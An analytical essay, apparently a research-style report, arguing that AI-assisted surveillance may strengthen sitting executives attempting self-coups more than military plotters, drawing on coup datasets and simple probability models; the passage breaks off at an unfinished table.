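# How AI Surveillance Can Favor a Sitting Executive Who Attempts a Self-Coup

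## What self-coups are, and the argument about surveillance

A self-coup, or *autogolpe* in Spanish, is an illegal move by a sitting leader against other state institutions, usually the legislature or the courts, to stay in office or gain power. Political scientists call this leader the incumbent. Because the incumbent holds the top executive office, much of the state already takes orders from them when the self-coup begins.

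Governments maintain police and intelligence services partly to find people who are planning something in secret. AI tools can add to this ability, called detection capacity here, but more of it may not make a democracy safer from everyone who plots to overthrow it. Suppose that a colonel and a president are both preparing to seize power illegally. Each needs accomplices, has to give instructions, and leaves traces in phone records and travel logs that a good enough system could pick out. The analysts who find these traces report to superiors who answer to the president, whether the traces are the colonel's or the president's own.

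### Coups, self-coups and executive aggrandizement

The word "coup" once meant something close to what "self-coup" means now. *A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the French scholar Gabriel Naudé used it in 1639 for bold acts by princes outside the common law, supposedly for the general good. Louis XIII's campaign against the Huguenots at La Rochelle in 1628 was the model case. After the French Revolution, writers began using the word for acts against rulers too. By the 1960s, armies were overthrowing governments across the Middle East, Africa, Asia and Latin America, and scholars mostly thought of coups as the work of soldiers.

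In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup attempt as an illegal and visible effort by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. Many researchers now use this definition. The Chilean army's overthrow of President Salvador Allende in 1973 is a textbook example. The definition excludes power grabs by the chief executive, because the chief executive must be the target, so Powell and Thyne removed 52 such power grabs from their list of candidate events.

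Those discarded events are the self-coups. In Asia Times in December 2024, John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile the Colpus dataset of coups, described them as "coups in reverse", in which the incumbent takes or sponsors illegal action against others in the regime. Tunisia's President Kais Saied carried one out in July 2021 by pushing aside parliament and the judiciary. South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted one by declaring martial law in December 2024 but failed.

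Executive aggrandizement is slower and formally legal. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses the term for elected leaders who weaken the checks on their power one at a time, through legislation, referendums or decrees, so they can present each change as the product of a democratic mandate. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government passed a law in 2014 that let the justice minister directly appoint members of the council overseeing judges. Within six months, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

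### Where the categories run together

Coups and self-coups are fairly easy to tell apart, because the incumbent is the target of a coup but the perpetrator of a self-coup. It is harder to distinguish self-coups from aggrandizement, which is incremental and quasi-legal. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, treats the two as overlapping and notes that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened. Goldsmith defines self-coups as sudden, illegal and directly involving the incumbent. Suddenness and illegality are matters of degree, though the incumbent's direct involvement may not be, so alongside 147 events that met the criteria, Goldsmith recorded 90 more that came close.

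Bermeo's own test is stricter. She defines an executive coup as a freely elected leader suspending the constitution outright and amassing power in one sweep. Taken literally, that would exclude most of what others count, because Chin and Wright find that only about one in five self-coup leaders suspends or annuls the constitution. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) uses a broader definition, which covers any organized, illegal and coercive effort by a chief executive to impede another branch of government to keep or expand power, even if the branch stays open afterwards. It therefore classifies Donald Trump's attempt to stop Congress from certifying the 2020 election as a failed self-coup. Bermeo's definition would exclude that attempt because nobody suspended the constitution.

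Legality is also a hard test to apply. Chin and Wright decline to count Bolivia in 2017 as a self-coup, when President Evo Morales got around presidential term limits with the courts' approval, because the procedure was constitutional. Ecuador is harder to classify. In 2007 President Rafael Correa persuaded a newly elected constitutional assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its lawmaking. Bermeo classifies this as aggrandizement, with good reason, since 82 percent of voters had endorsed the assembly in a referendum. But to a member of that Congress, the outcome must have looked much like Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori closed the legislature in what Bermeo calls an executive coup.

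Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba, in the collection by Powell and colleagues, suggest no longer asking what is "really" a coup. They would instead sort events by whether they remove a leader or keep one in power, and by whether the means are at least ostensibly constitutional. Under this scheme, self-coups use unconstitutional means, as coups do, but their purpose is to keep a leader in power, as is the purpose of much of what Bermeo calls aggrandizement.

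The same leader can move from one category to another. Pion-Berlin and colleagues point out that legal overreach may set the stage for a later self-coup. Cinar (2021), in *Riding the Democracy Train*, formally models the choice between the two routes. In the model, a leader with military backing could succeed at a self-coup but, if popular, still prefers lawful means, because they provide a guise of legality and can yield more power than a self-coup. If that is right, the type of power grab depends less on the leader's intentions than on the leader's popularity and the army's loyalty.

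For this reason some scholars use a single broad term. *Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik 2019) uses "executive takeover" for any case in which an elected incumbent ends democracy, suddenly or gradually. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) uses a similar term that also covers autocrats who free themselves from their colleagues' control. These broad terms are convenient for counting cases, but they obscure a difference that matters for surveillance. A sudden and illegal takeover needs secret preparation, which a detection system might in principle uncover, while a takeover by referendum involves very little to detect.

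### Who looks for plots, and who gives them orders

Three kinds of state body do most of the surveillance. Police intelligence units gather information on extremist groups, organized crime and, often, protest movements. Domestic intelligence services, such as Britain's MI5 or Germany's Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, investigate espionage, terrorism and subversion, and in many countries they have no powers of arrest. The American FBI combines this work with ordinary policing. Military counterintelligence looks for spies and disloyalty inside the armed forces. It is the most directly relevant to coups, because officers planning one have to recruit other officers.

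In a presidential system, these bodies ultimately answer to the president. The president appoints the ministers and usually the agency heads, sometimes with the legislature's consent, and can dismiss most of them without it. The director of the FBI answers to the attorney general, and the president can fire both. The director's ten-year term, which was meant to outlast any one administration, doesn't prevent this. American military counterintelligence units answer through the civilian heads of the armed services and the secretary of defense to the president as commander in chief. Congress can question these officials and cut their budgets, but it can remove the president only through impeachment.

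Parliamentary systems also put intelligence agencies under ministers. MI5 works under the authority of the home secretary. Germany's domestic service is under the interior minister, and its military counterintelligence service is under the defense minister. These ministers in turn depend on the prime minister or chancellor. Unlike in a presidential system, parliament can replace the head of government by withdrawing its confidence, without proving an offense. That power is a real check when the majority is willing to use it, but while the majority stays loyal, a prime minister may command the agencies about as securely as a president does.

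In federal countries, however, much of the police answers to states or cities, whose leaders may belong to the opposition. Many democracies require a body outside the executive, typically a court, to approve the most intrusive surveillance before it starts. Statutes may also forbid partisan work; the 1989 act governing MI5 bars it from furthering the interests of any political party. These rules restrict what an agency may do, but they mostly don't change who receives its reports.

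Outside checks on surveillance can also disappear. One Turkish law that Bermeo discusses empowered the National Intelligence Organization, whose head the president appoints, to collect information from any entity in the country without judicial permission or review. This step in executive aggrandizement both expanded the state's capacity for detection and removed the judicial check on it.

### The argument

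Pion-Berlin and colleagues stress that presidents need co-conspirators to carry out a self-coup. A president may have no coercive means of his or her own, and courts and legislatures will not voluntarily comply with a plainly unconstitutional order. They may also strike the order down or impeach the president. The armed forces are the most valuable accomplice because soldiers can choose whether to neutralize that threat. A leader considering a self-coup therefore needs to know in advance which commanders would obey, who would warn the opposition, and which officials are already organizing to resist. An agency with strong detection capacity is well placed to find out.

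The argument that AI surveillance favors such a leader can then be put in four steps:

1. In a democracy, the incumbent is the likeliest usurper.
2. The incumbent directs the agencies that detect conspiracies.
3. AI makes detection cheaper and stronger.
4. So AI strengthens the actor whom a democracy has most reason to fear, unless someone moves control of the tools out of that actor's hands.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims. The fourth step draws the conclusion, with an escape clause attached.

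Historical counts could refute premise 1. Svolik's figures support it, with executive takeovers accounting for four in five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s, but most of those takeovers were gradual and at least formally legal. The argument applies best to secret and illegal seizures of power. If soldiers attempt those more often than incumbents do, the premise fails in the cases where detecting plots matters most. It might also hold in some democracies but fail in others, such as young ones with a restless army.

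Premise 2, that incumbents direct the agencies, would be too simple if agencies had often investigated their own head of government and completed the investigation, or if staff or an authorizing court had often stopped an incumbent from turning a service on opponents. Such evidence of conduct would be more informative than an organization chart, because a formally independent service may be full of loyalists, while many staff in a subordinate one may be willing to go to a judge.

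Premise 3 claims that detection gets both cheaper and stronger. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor of sustaining surveillance at scale, which supports the first claim. The second depends on accuracy, and because plotters are rare, even a low error rate can flag many more loyal soldiers than plotters. In a hypothetical army of 100,000 with 20 plotters, software that flags 95 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would pick out 19 plotters along with about 1,000 loyal soldiers. Records of this sort of failure, or of conspirators who evaded the tools by meeting in person, would count against the premise.

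Such records are hard to come by. Coup datasets are not much help, because Powell and Thyne, like several others, leave out plots that never became attempts. They do so for sensible reasons, since the press often misses such plots and governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. When Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in October 2000, there was no way to tell whether they would have acted. Without reliable records of plots, a fall in coup attempts could mean either that detection had improved or that fewer people were plotting. Poor accuracy would weaken premise 3, but it would not necessarily make the tools less useful to a usurper, because a leader who wants a pretext for a purge may not mind the thousand false alarms.

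The conclusion could fail even if all three premises are true. Incumbents who end democracies may succeed mainly because voters tolerate it. Svolik's survey experiments in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States found many people willing to overlook undemocratic conduct by a candidate from their own side, and a leader with that kind of support may have little need for surveillance. Soldiers might also refuse unconstitutional orders at the last moment, for reasons that earlier monitoring would not have revealed. The conclusion would also be in doubt if the same tools prevented enough military coups to outweigh the help they give to incumbents. Moving control of surveillance to courts or parliaments, the argument's escape clause, would be no remedy if incumbents misuse surveillance just as often where those bodies already control it.

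## How often sitting leaders, rather than outsiders, end democracies

Besides incumbents, soldiers are the main threat to democracy. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026), a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, shows that soldiers led most coups and civilians only a small number. Whether the incumbent is the most likely usurper therefore depends on whether presidents and prime ministers end more democracies than military officers do. They have in recent decades, but officers have ended many more over the whole history of modern democracy. For sudden and illegal seizures of power, the kind that a detection system might uncover, the gap between the two groups is smaller than the best-known figures suggest.

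### Takeovers and coups since 1789

Svolik based the four-in-five figure on ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that classifies countries each year as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. He collected every case from 1973 to 2018 in which a country lost the status of Free or Partly Free, then sorted these 197 downgrades by cause. Executive takeovers account for 88 and military coups for 46. Of the rest, 21 reflected political instability, 15 were cases in which an unelected government became more repressive, 14 reflected civil conflict, and 13 fitted no category clearly. Takeovers make up 45 percent of all the downgrades, or 66 percent of takeovers and coups combined. Before the 1990s, takeovers were only slightly more common than coups. The four-in-five share applies to the years since 2000.

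In an earlier count, by contrast, most democratic breakdowns were military coups. *The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014) reported 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 were military coups, 27 were takeovers by sitting leaders, six happened during civil wars, and two happened during popular uprisings.

Most of the difference comes from the periods covered. Coups were the main way democracies broke down during the Cold War, and the later count begins after much of it had passed. The later count also uses a lower standard for breakdown. It includes a fall from Free to Partly Free, such as Hungary's in 2019, although Hungary still held contested elections. This standard probably raises the share of breakdowns attributed to incumbents, because they tend to weaken a democracy gradually, while a junta usually abolishes it in a day.

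*Which Democracies Will Last* (Svolik 2014) uses a change-point model to look for an age at which a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. Svolik found that the risk of a coup falls from 1 in 33 a year to 1 in 200 at about two decades, but found no such drop for takeovers by incumbents. Over twenty years, these rates give a new democracy a 46 percent chance of falling to a coup and an older one about a 10 percent chance. An older democracy would therefore be in more danger from its incumbent than from a coup if its yearly risk of a takeover were above 1 in 200.

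This is good evidence that coups become rarer as a democracy ages, but weaker evidence that takeovers don't, because a moderate decline could easily go undetected in 27 cases spread over two centuries. Chin and Wright argue in Asia Times that self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies, which have built up civic and social assets they call "democratic capital". Both views could be right if old democracies resist sudden seizures of power better than slow ones.

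### Counting self-coups

Because many takeovers are gradual and formally legal, counts of self-coups bear more directly on the argument about surveillance. These counts vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Chin and Wright look for illegal acts by elected leaders. Zhu Qi, a political scientist at the University of Essex, counts "autocoups", in which leaders prolong their time in office. Zhu's June 2024 working paper, *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, listed 106 attempts, 86 of them successful. By September 2024, Zhu's finished doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, had cut the total to 83, though it covered three more years. Pion-Berlin and colleagues started with the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a worldwide register at the University of Illinois, and kept the 31 cases that fitted their definition.

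| Source | Period | What counts | Cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | 1945–2024 | Illegal moves by elected leaders against others in the regime | 46 | More than four in five |
| Zhu, working paper | 1945–2020 | Illegitimate extensions of a leader's tenure | 106 | 86 (81%) |
| Zhu, thesis | 1945–2023 | Extra-constitutional extensions of tenure beyond the original limit | 83 | 64 (77%) |
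| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | 1951–2021 | Coercive interference with another branch | 31 | 2 of 7 in presidential democracies, 2 of 2 in parliamentary ones, 18 of 21 in dictatorships |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | Rapid, illegitimate moves to keep or extend power | 147, plus 90 near misses | – |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | Takeovers by leaders of any kind of regime | 495 events, 279 leaders | – |

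Only Chin and Wright restrict themselves to elected leaders, so the larger totals alone are weak evidence about democracies. Goldsmith drew on eight existing datasets and new research, and including all 90 near misses would have raised the total by 61 percent. Zhu reviewed the 279 cases in Baturo and Tolstrup's data and excluded 229 because the leader had gained power without trying to stay in office longer. For the same reason, Fujimori's closure of Peru's Congress in 1992 enters Zhu's data only with the 1993 constitution, which allowed him to run again. Zhu also includes changes made through formally legal channels, such as the amendment that let Argentina's President Carlos Menem seek a second term. Menem won that term, but he left office after failing to get a third, and Argentina remained a democracy.

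The claim that four in five self-coups succeed is less secure than it looks. Only four of the nine attempts that Pion-Berlin and colleagues place in democracies succeeded. Reclassifying one would change the success rate by 11 percentage points, and some classifications are debatable. In 2020, El Salvador's President Nayib Bukele took armed soldiers and police into the legislature to demand approval of a loan, then backed down when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Pion-Berlin and colleagues call this a failed self-coup, but Chin and Wright apparently do not. They know of only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and Bukele stayed much longer than a year.

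Success also depends on the method. In Zhu's data, all ten attempts to abolish term limits succeeded, as did all seven declarations of a leader for life, while attempts to permit re-election succeeded in 26 of 37 cases. Refusing to accept an election defeat failed in all three cases in Zhu's table, though the accompanying text mentions one success in four. Zhu concludes that the legality of the move matters less than the incumbent's control of the courts, the legislature and the security forces. If so, a high success rate partly reflects what the leader did beforehand to gain that control.

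Incumbents also look less dangerous when one counts events instead of comparing rates. In Zhu's data, 36 percent of autocoups and 20 percent of coups took place in democracies, but coups are so much more common that these shares amount to 30 autocoups and 99 coup attempts. Chin and Wright count 46 self-coups, which leaves a smaller gap. If four in five of those self-coups and half of the coup attempts succeeded, there were about 37 successful self-coups by elected leaders and about 50 successful coups. This estimate is rough because it mixes two datasets and assumes that coups succeed as often in democracies as elsewhere, but it suggests that since the Second World War soldiers have overthrown somewhat more elected governments than incumbents have subverted by sudden illegal means.

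According to Chin and Wright, self-coups became the leading cause of democratic breakdown after the fall of the Soviet Union, and a third of all self-coup attempts by elected leaders came in the decade before their article. They suspect the recent rise is partly because democracies have become less willing to punish coup leaders by withholding recognition, aid or trade, and partly because politics in many countries has come to revolve around individual leaders, but they say it needs more research.

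### What success rates leave out

Self-coups succeed 80 percent of the time and coups 50 percent, but this may be only because presidents are choosier about when to act, not because self-coups are easier. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, an economics working paper, argues that coup plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk. If so, their success rate depends on their own risks and rewards, and we can infer little from it about the regimes they attack.

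This reasoning can be simplified to one inequality. Let *G* be what a plotter gains by succeeding and *L* what the plotter loses by failing, both compared with doing nothing. If the probability of success is *p*, an attempt is worthwhile when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). A plotter whose potential loss equals the potential gain will therefore act only if the probability of success is above one half, and this threshold rises to four fifths if the loss is four times the gain.

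A president who is about to lose office should accept much worse odds of success than one who has several safe years left to lose and can wait. Several of the presidents whose self-coups failed were in this position. Guatemala's Jorge Serrano feared impeachment over corruption, Indonesia's Abdurrahman Wahid was already facing impeachment, and Yahya Jammeh in Gambia and Donald Trump in the United States had lost elections. Pion-Berlin and colleagues instead attribute the failures to the armed forces withholding their support. The two explanations are compatible, since generals have less reason to help a president who will soon be gone.

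If Capozza is right, success rates are a poor measure of how surveillance affects self-coups. If better surveillance made self-coups safer for presidents, some who would have hesitated would go ahead, and the number of attempts could rise considerably while the success rate stayed about the same. Capozza notes that the success rate of coups has hardly changed even as the number of attempts has fallen sharply.

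Success rates also leave out plots that end before anyone acts. The Cline Center is unusual in recording them. Its 2026 data cover 1945 to early 2026 and list 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that the authorities or others thwarted before the plotters acted. Plotters succeeded in 54 percent of the cases in which they acted, but in only 41 percent of all cases, including the conspiracies. The number of recorded conspiracies depends heavily on how hard researchers look. It has grown by almost half since the Center's 2022 edition, which had 188, while the number of successful coups has grown by 7 percent. Part of this growth came from older events that the coders had missed.

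The gap in the record is probably worse for self-coups. A government that uncovers a plot against itself has reason to announce it, but a president who sounds out a few generals and drops the idea when they discourage it has every reason to keep quiet. Evidence occasionally comes out. Pion-Berlin and colleagues recount that Christopher Miller, the acting US defense secretary in January 2021, believed Trump and his advisers were considering martial law. But nobody has a list of such cases, and counting them would surely lower the success rate of self-coups.

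Researchers also measure success over different lengths of time. Powell and Thyne require the plotters to hold power for seven days, while Zhu's working paper requires an autocoup to last six months. A military coup can also interrupt a leader's own takeover. Egypt's Mohamed Morsi granted himself broad powers by decree a few months after winning the presidency in 2012. The army removed him in July 2013, so the event was recorded as a coup, and Svolik observes that we will never know whether Morsi would have allowed another competitive election.

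### The dispute over the United States

Chin and Wright include Trump's conduct after the 2020 election because he pressed local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the result. Two days after the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, the Cline Center's researchers held off on classifying it because they could not tell whether anyone had organized it or whether the attackers meant to change who governed. Within three weeks they had enough evidence on both points. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) uses later sworn testimony to classify the event as both an attempted self-coup involving the president and a "dissident coup" by groups in the crowd.

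Jonathan Powell, Thyne's co-author on the coup dataset, rejects the label in *Why We Don't Call January 6 a Coup* (Powell 2023). He keeps to the rule that a coup must target the incumbent, who on January 6 was Trump. Scholars did not generally speak of coups when Laurent Gbagbo tried to undermine the result of Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, or when Jammeh rejected his defeat in 2016, and Powell thinks consistency requires treating the United States the same way. He also worries that what scholars know about preventing coups would not apply, because it comes from studying attacks on incumbents. The usual remedies strengthen the incumbent against challengers, which is the opposite of what a country needs when the incumbent is breaking the rules.

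Powell objects mainly to the word "coup". He describes Trump's plan as an attempt to keep power by extraconstitutional means, which is close to what others call a self-coup. In *Was the U.S. Capitol riot really a coup*, Singh raised a more basic doubt about the facts, concluding from what was known at the time that the riot was not a coup. Singh also thought that the police could easily deal with the rioters, who lacked the protection of state authority. The Senate acquitted Trump in February 2021, and the federal criminal case over the election ended without a trial after he won the presidency again in 2024, so no jury has ruled on how far he directed events.

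Removing the United States, a failed attempt, from Chin and Wright's 46 cases would raise the success rate by less than two percentage points. But the United States is the clearest example of a long-established democracy on their list, and without it there would be less evidence that such countries face self-coups at all.

### The coups in Africa, and where the premise holds

Svolik's later figures stop in 2018, just before a new run of military coups. Since August 2020, soldiers have seized power twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and once each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Someone who looked only at these years and places would conclude that military officers are the most likely to seize power illegally, and that elected governments need more help detecting plots.

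Some of these coups did not overthrow a democracy. The Bongo family had ruled Gabon since 1967. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé had already pushed through a new constitution and used it to win a third term. According to LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project, more than 90 percent of coups have occurred under non-democratic governments. Zhu's figure is about 80 percent, and the difference probably comes from different definitions of democracy.

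Coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger removed presidents who had won elections. All three democracies were young. Mali had returned to elections in 2013, Burkina Faso in 2015 and Niger in 2011, each after a period of military or transitional rule. These coups fit Svolik's model, in which the risk of a coup falls after two decades of democracy and coups are most likely in former military dictatorships. For countries like these, the premise that sitting leaders end democracies more often than outsiders do is false. Africa has had 36 autocoups in 29 countries by Zhu's count, but it has had 219 coup attempts since 1950.

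The premise is most plausible for presidential democracies that have gone two decades or more without military rule. Zhu found that 29 of the 30 autocoups in democracies took place in presidential systems, and Svolik found that takeovers were more likely under presidential constitutions. South Korea fits this pattern well. Its military dictatorship ended in 1987, and its elected president sent troops to the legislature 37 years later.

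In established parliamentary democracies, sitting leaders are more likely than outsiders to end democracy only if gradual takeovers count as well as sudden self-coups, which are very rare there. An incumbent who does end democracy is likely to use elections and legislation, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary, and so has much less need for a secret plot. In Thailand, the army is still a greater threat to democracy than the prime minister. It has ruled repeatedly and last overthrew an elected government in 2014.

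## Why better detection of plots does not threaten both sides equally

Better detection hinders a colonel planning a coup, but its effect on a president planning a self-coup depends on what the agency does with its findings. Basic probability is enough to calculate the difference between the two cases.

### A colonel's plot and a president's

Suppose a colonel belongs to a group of *n* plotters, and an intelligence agency has a probability *p* of detecting each of them before they act. If the detections are independent and finding one plotter exposes the whole plot, the plot stays secret with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group of 20, that probability is 36 percent when *p* is 0.05 and 12 percent when *p* is 0.10.

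The colonel can respond by recruiting fewer people. Ten plotters at *p* = 0.10 are about as likely to stay hidden as 20 at *p* = 0.05, so doubling the agency's chance of finding each plotter roughly halves the number of people he can recruit at the same risk. The independence assumption is doubtful, though. If all 20 leave their phones at home on the same evenings, the agency may well find either all of them or none, which makes the plot safer than the formula implies. But a large group also leaves patterns of contact that no single member would.

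If the agency reports only to the president, detecting the president's own accomplices does not stop the plot. It only tells the president that the agency has noticed them, which is useful information for the president. The plan can still come out if an accomplice refuses to take part, someone leaks it, or a court, legislature or newspaper discovers it independently.

Most agencies fall somewhere between perfect obedience and perfect independence. Let *a* be the probability that an agency that has detected the president's plot acts against its own chief, for example by taking the evidence to a prosecutor. The plot then gets past the agency with probability 1 − *a*[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]. If *a* is 1, this reduces to the colonel's formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *a* is 0, the plot always gets past, however good the agency's tools are.

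| Chance that a plot of 20 gets past the agency | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel | 36% | 12% |
| President, *a* = 0.5 | 68% | 56% |
| President, *a* = 0.1 | 94% | 91% |
| President, *a* = 0 | 100% | 100% |

Any improvement in detection therefore lowers the president's chances by only a fraction *a* of the amount it lowers the colonel's. When *a* is 0.1, doubling *p* lowers the colonel's chances by 24 percentage points and the president's by about 2.

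The president gains overall if the same tools also help in choosing accomplices. Let *r* be the probability that a given accomplice refuses and exposes the plan. If *r* is 0.05, a president with 20 accomplices has a 36 percent chance that none of them does so. Data on officers' loyalties might let the president leave out the likeliest objectors and bring *r* down to 0.02, which would raise that chance to 67 percent. If one new system both doubles *p* and reduces *r* in this way, and *a* is 0.1, the president's overall chance of keeping the plan from coming out rises from 34 to 61 percent. The colonel has no such data, so the colonel's *r* stays at 0.05 and the chance falls from 13 to 4 percent.

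These inputs are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on them. With *a* at 0.1, the president breaks even if *r* falls only from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. With *a* at 0.5, *r* has to fall to 4.1 percent. If the agency were as willing to act against the president as against the colonel, even a circle with no reluctant members would not offset the doubling of *p*.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, uses the same (1 − *p*)ⁿ expression for conspiracies exposed by whistle-blowers or mistakes, leaving out discovery by outsiders. From three exposed scandals, Grimes estimated the chance that any one insider causes a fatal leak in a given year. It was about 4 in a million for PRISM, the American internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed, and about 2.5 in 10,000 for the FBI's unsound forensic tests. Even at the higher rate, a group of 20 would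 have only a 0.5 percent chance of a leak in a year.

Grimes meant these leak rates as low estimates, and counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM. The rates are probably much too low for a self-coup, because an official who hears that the president wants legislators arrested has more reason to speak up than one who hears about sloppy forensic hair analysis. Still, if leaks are nearly this rare, a president whose agency never acts against its chief faces little risk of exposure until the orders go out.

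### What would make an agency act against its chief

The probability *a* can change within the same agency. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn 2013) models a ruler who orders something illegal and the officials who decide how much effort to put into carrying it out. An official's expected penalty for obeying is the chance that the ruler later loses power, multiplied by the chance that a new government then holds the official to account and by the size of the penalty, which grows with the official's effort. Such penalties can come quickly or slowly. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police officers within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, while courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after their dictatorships ended.

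The officials' effort also helps to keep the ruler in power. Obeying is fairly safe when officials expect one another to obey, because the ruler looks secure and punishment looks unlikely. If they expect one another to make little effort, the ruler looks weak and obeying becomes dangerous. Both outcomes can be stable under the same laws and penalties. Dragu and Polborn infer that a widely known legal rule may restrain a ruler partly by shaping what officials expect of one another.

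By the same logic, an analyst who finds evidence against the president will be more willing to take it to a prosecutor if colleagues seem likely to support the move. So *a* could jump from near zero to a substantial level after a single resignation or court ruling, and fall again just as fast. But the model is about foot-dragging, which an analyst can do quietly. Reporting one's own chief takes more courage, so *a* is probably lower than a general reluctance to obey illegal orders would suggest.

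An agency also has interests of its own. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models how authoritarian rulers manage the security agencies that stop opponents from organizing. In the model, agents can enrich themselves by using political influence to take a share of what the ruler gains from power, or through corruption that leaves the ruler's share alone. Even so, both the ruler and the agents do better when only political influence is available, and the ruler is more likely to survive, because opportunities for corruption distort the agents' incentives to prevent threats.

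Neither of these temptations would lead an agent to go to a prosecutor. A spy chief who behaved like the agents in this model and learned of a president's illegal plan would ask for a bigger share of the proceeds. The result doesn't carry over directly to elected governments, where courts, journalists and oppositions may reward a more public-spirited response. But it does suggest that an agency can be at odds with the executive it serves without helping to protect the constitution.

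The same conflicts of interest limit *p*. *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) shows in another formal model that higher security spending can go with lower repressive capacity when corruption and similar problems are worse. A government that doubles its surveillance budget may therefore fall far short of doubling *p*, which would reduce both the danger to the colonel and the help to the president.

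### What models of coups leave out

Most formal work on coups takes the ruler's point of view. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) starts from the old problem that an army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. In the paper's model, the ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give the army. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever ends up in power still has to face the foreign or domestic threat that the army was meant to counter.

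Suppose the general values ruling at 1 and serving the present ruler at *b*, and loses *c* by attempting a coup. If *S* is the chance that the coup succeeds and *W* is the general's chance of then defeating the outside threat, a coup is worthwhile only when *W*(*S* − *b*) > *c*. With *S* at 0.8, *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.30, the general needs at least a 55 percent chance of defeating the threat. Increasing *c* to 0.40 raises this to 73 percent, and once *c* reaches 0.55 a coup is never worthwhile. Better detection would mainly raise *c* and perhaps also lower *S*.

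In this model, coups happen only when the general knows more than the ruler about how serious the threat is. If the ruler knows this too, he gives the army no more arms than will keep the general loyal. A ruler who overestimates the threat arms the general heavily, and the general, who knows that the threat is small, takes over. The ruler lacks information about enemies, which a system that searches for disloyal officers would not supply.

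The model gives the ruler no way to seize more power, so it does not cover what a ruler does after becoming safe from coups. In Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, a dictator can gain power at the expense of the ruling coalition, whose members may try to deter this by threatening a coup. If surveillance makes that threat empty, it removes the deterrent. A democracy should not have to rely on the threat of a coup, because elections and courts exist to restrain the leader. But surveillance could also weaken a lawful restraint, because officials who want to refuse an illegal order together may need to talk privately first.

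Soldiers can also be disloyal without plotting. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that armies can let a ruler fall by not defending the regime against an uprising. In this account, dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little motive to save the ruler. Soldiers who only intend to stand aside leave few traces of a conspiracy, and a president could find their inaction harder to predict than a coup.

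Another limit on detection comes from how coups work once they begin. In *Seizing Power*, Singh draws on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to argue that a coup is a coordination game, in which officers back whichever side they expect the others to back. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, contrasts this with Edward Luttwak's older view of the coup as a battle decided by secrecy, speed and tactical skill. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but they called off their attack on the parliament after Yeltsin's people persuaded the army and the public that the plotters' troops were deserting.

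If Singh is right, a coup needs only a small secret core and then a convincing bluff that most of the army has already joined. The colonel can keep *n* low, and good detection may come too late. But a president probably has an even greater advantage in coordination. Singh found that coups by senior generals succeed more often than those by junior officers, because generals have the connections to control what others believe. A president who gives orders through the normal chain of command should have even more control over those beliefs, and one who can read officers' messages during the crisis will know who is wavering, while the officers can only guess.

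This extension to self-coups is mostly untested. Singh's first case study is a self-coup, the Ghanaian ruler Ignatius Acheampong's 1975 purge of mid-level officers. But in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz objects that autocrats routinely carry out such purges and that this one gives Singh's theory only nominal support. Rabinowitz and Orbach also both point to Turkey in 2016, where the plotters seized a national broadcaster and still failed. President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that neither side in a modern coup can expect to silence the other, which makes a president's control of official channels less useful than it once was.

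### How large a rise in takeovers would cancel the gain

Suppose that better detection halves the number of successful coups but also makes executive takeovers more common. Svolik counts 88 executive takeovers and 46 military coups from 1973 to 2018. Halving the coups would have prevented 23 breakdowns, but 23 more takeovers, a rise of 26 percent, would have cancelled that gain. Since the 2000s, Svolik finds four takeovers for every coup, and at that ratio a rise of 12.5 percent would be enough.

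In general, if detection prevents a fraction *x* of coups, the gain disappears when takeovers rise by a fraction equal to *x* times the ratio of coups to takeovers. This break-even point depends heavily on which cases one counts.

| Cases counted | Incumbents | Coups | Rise that cancels a halving of coups |
|---|---|---|---|
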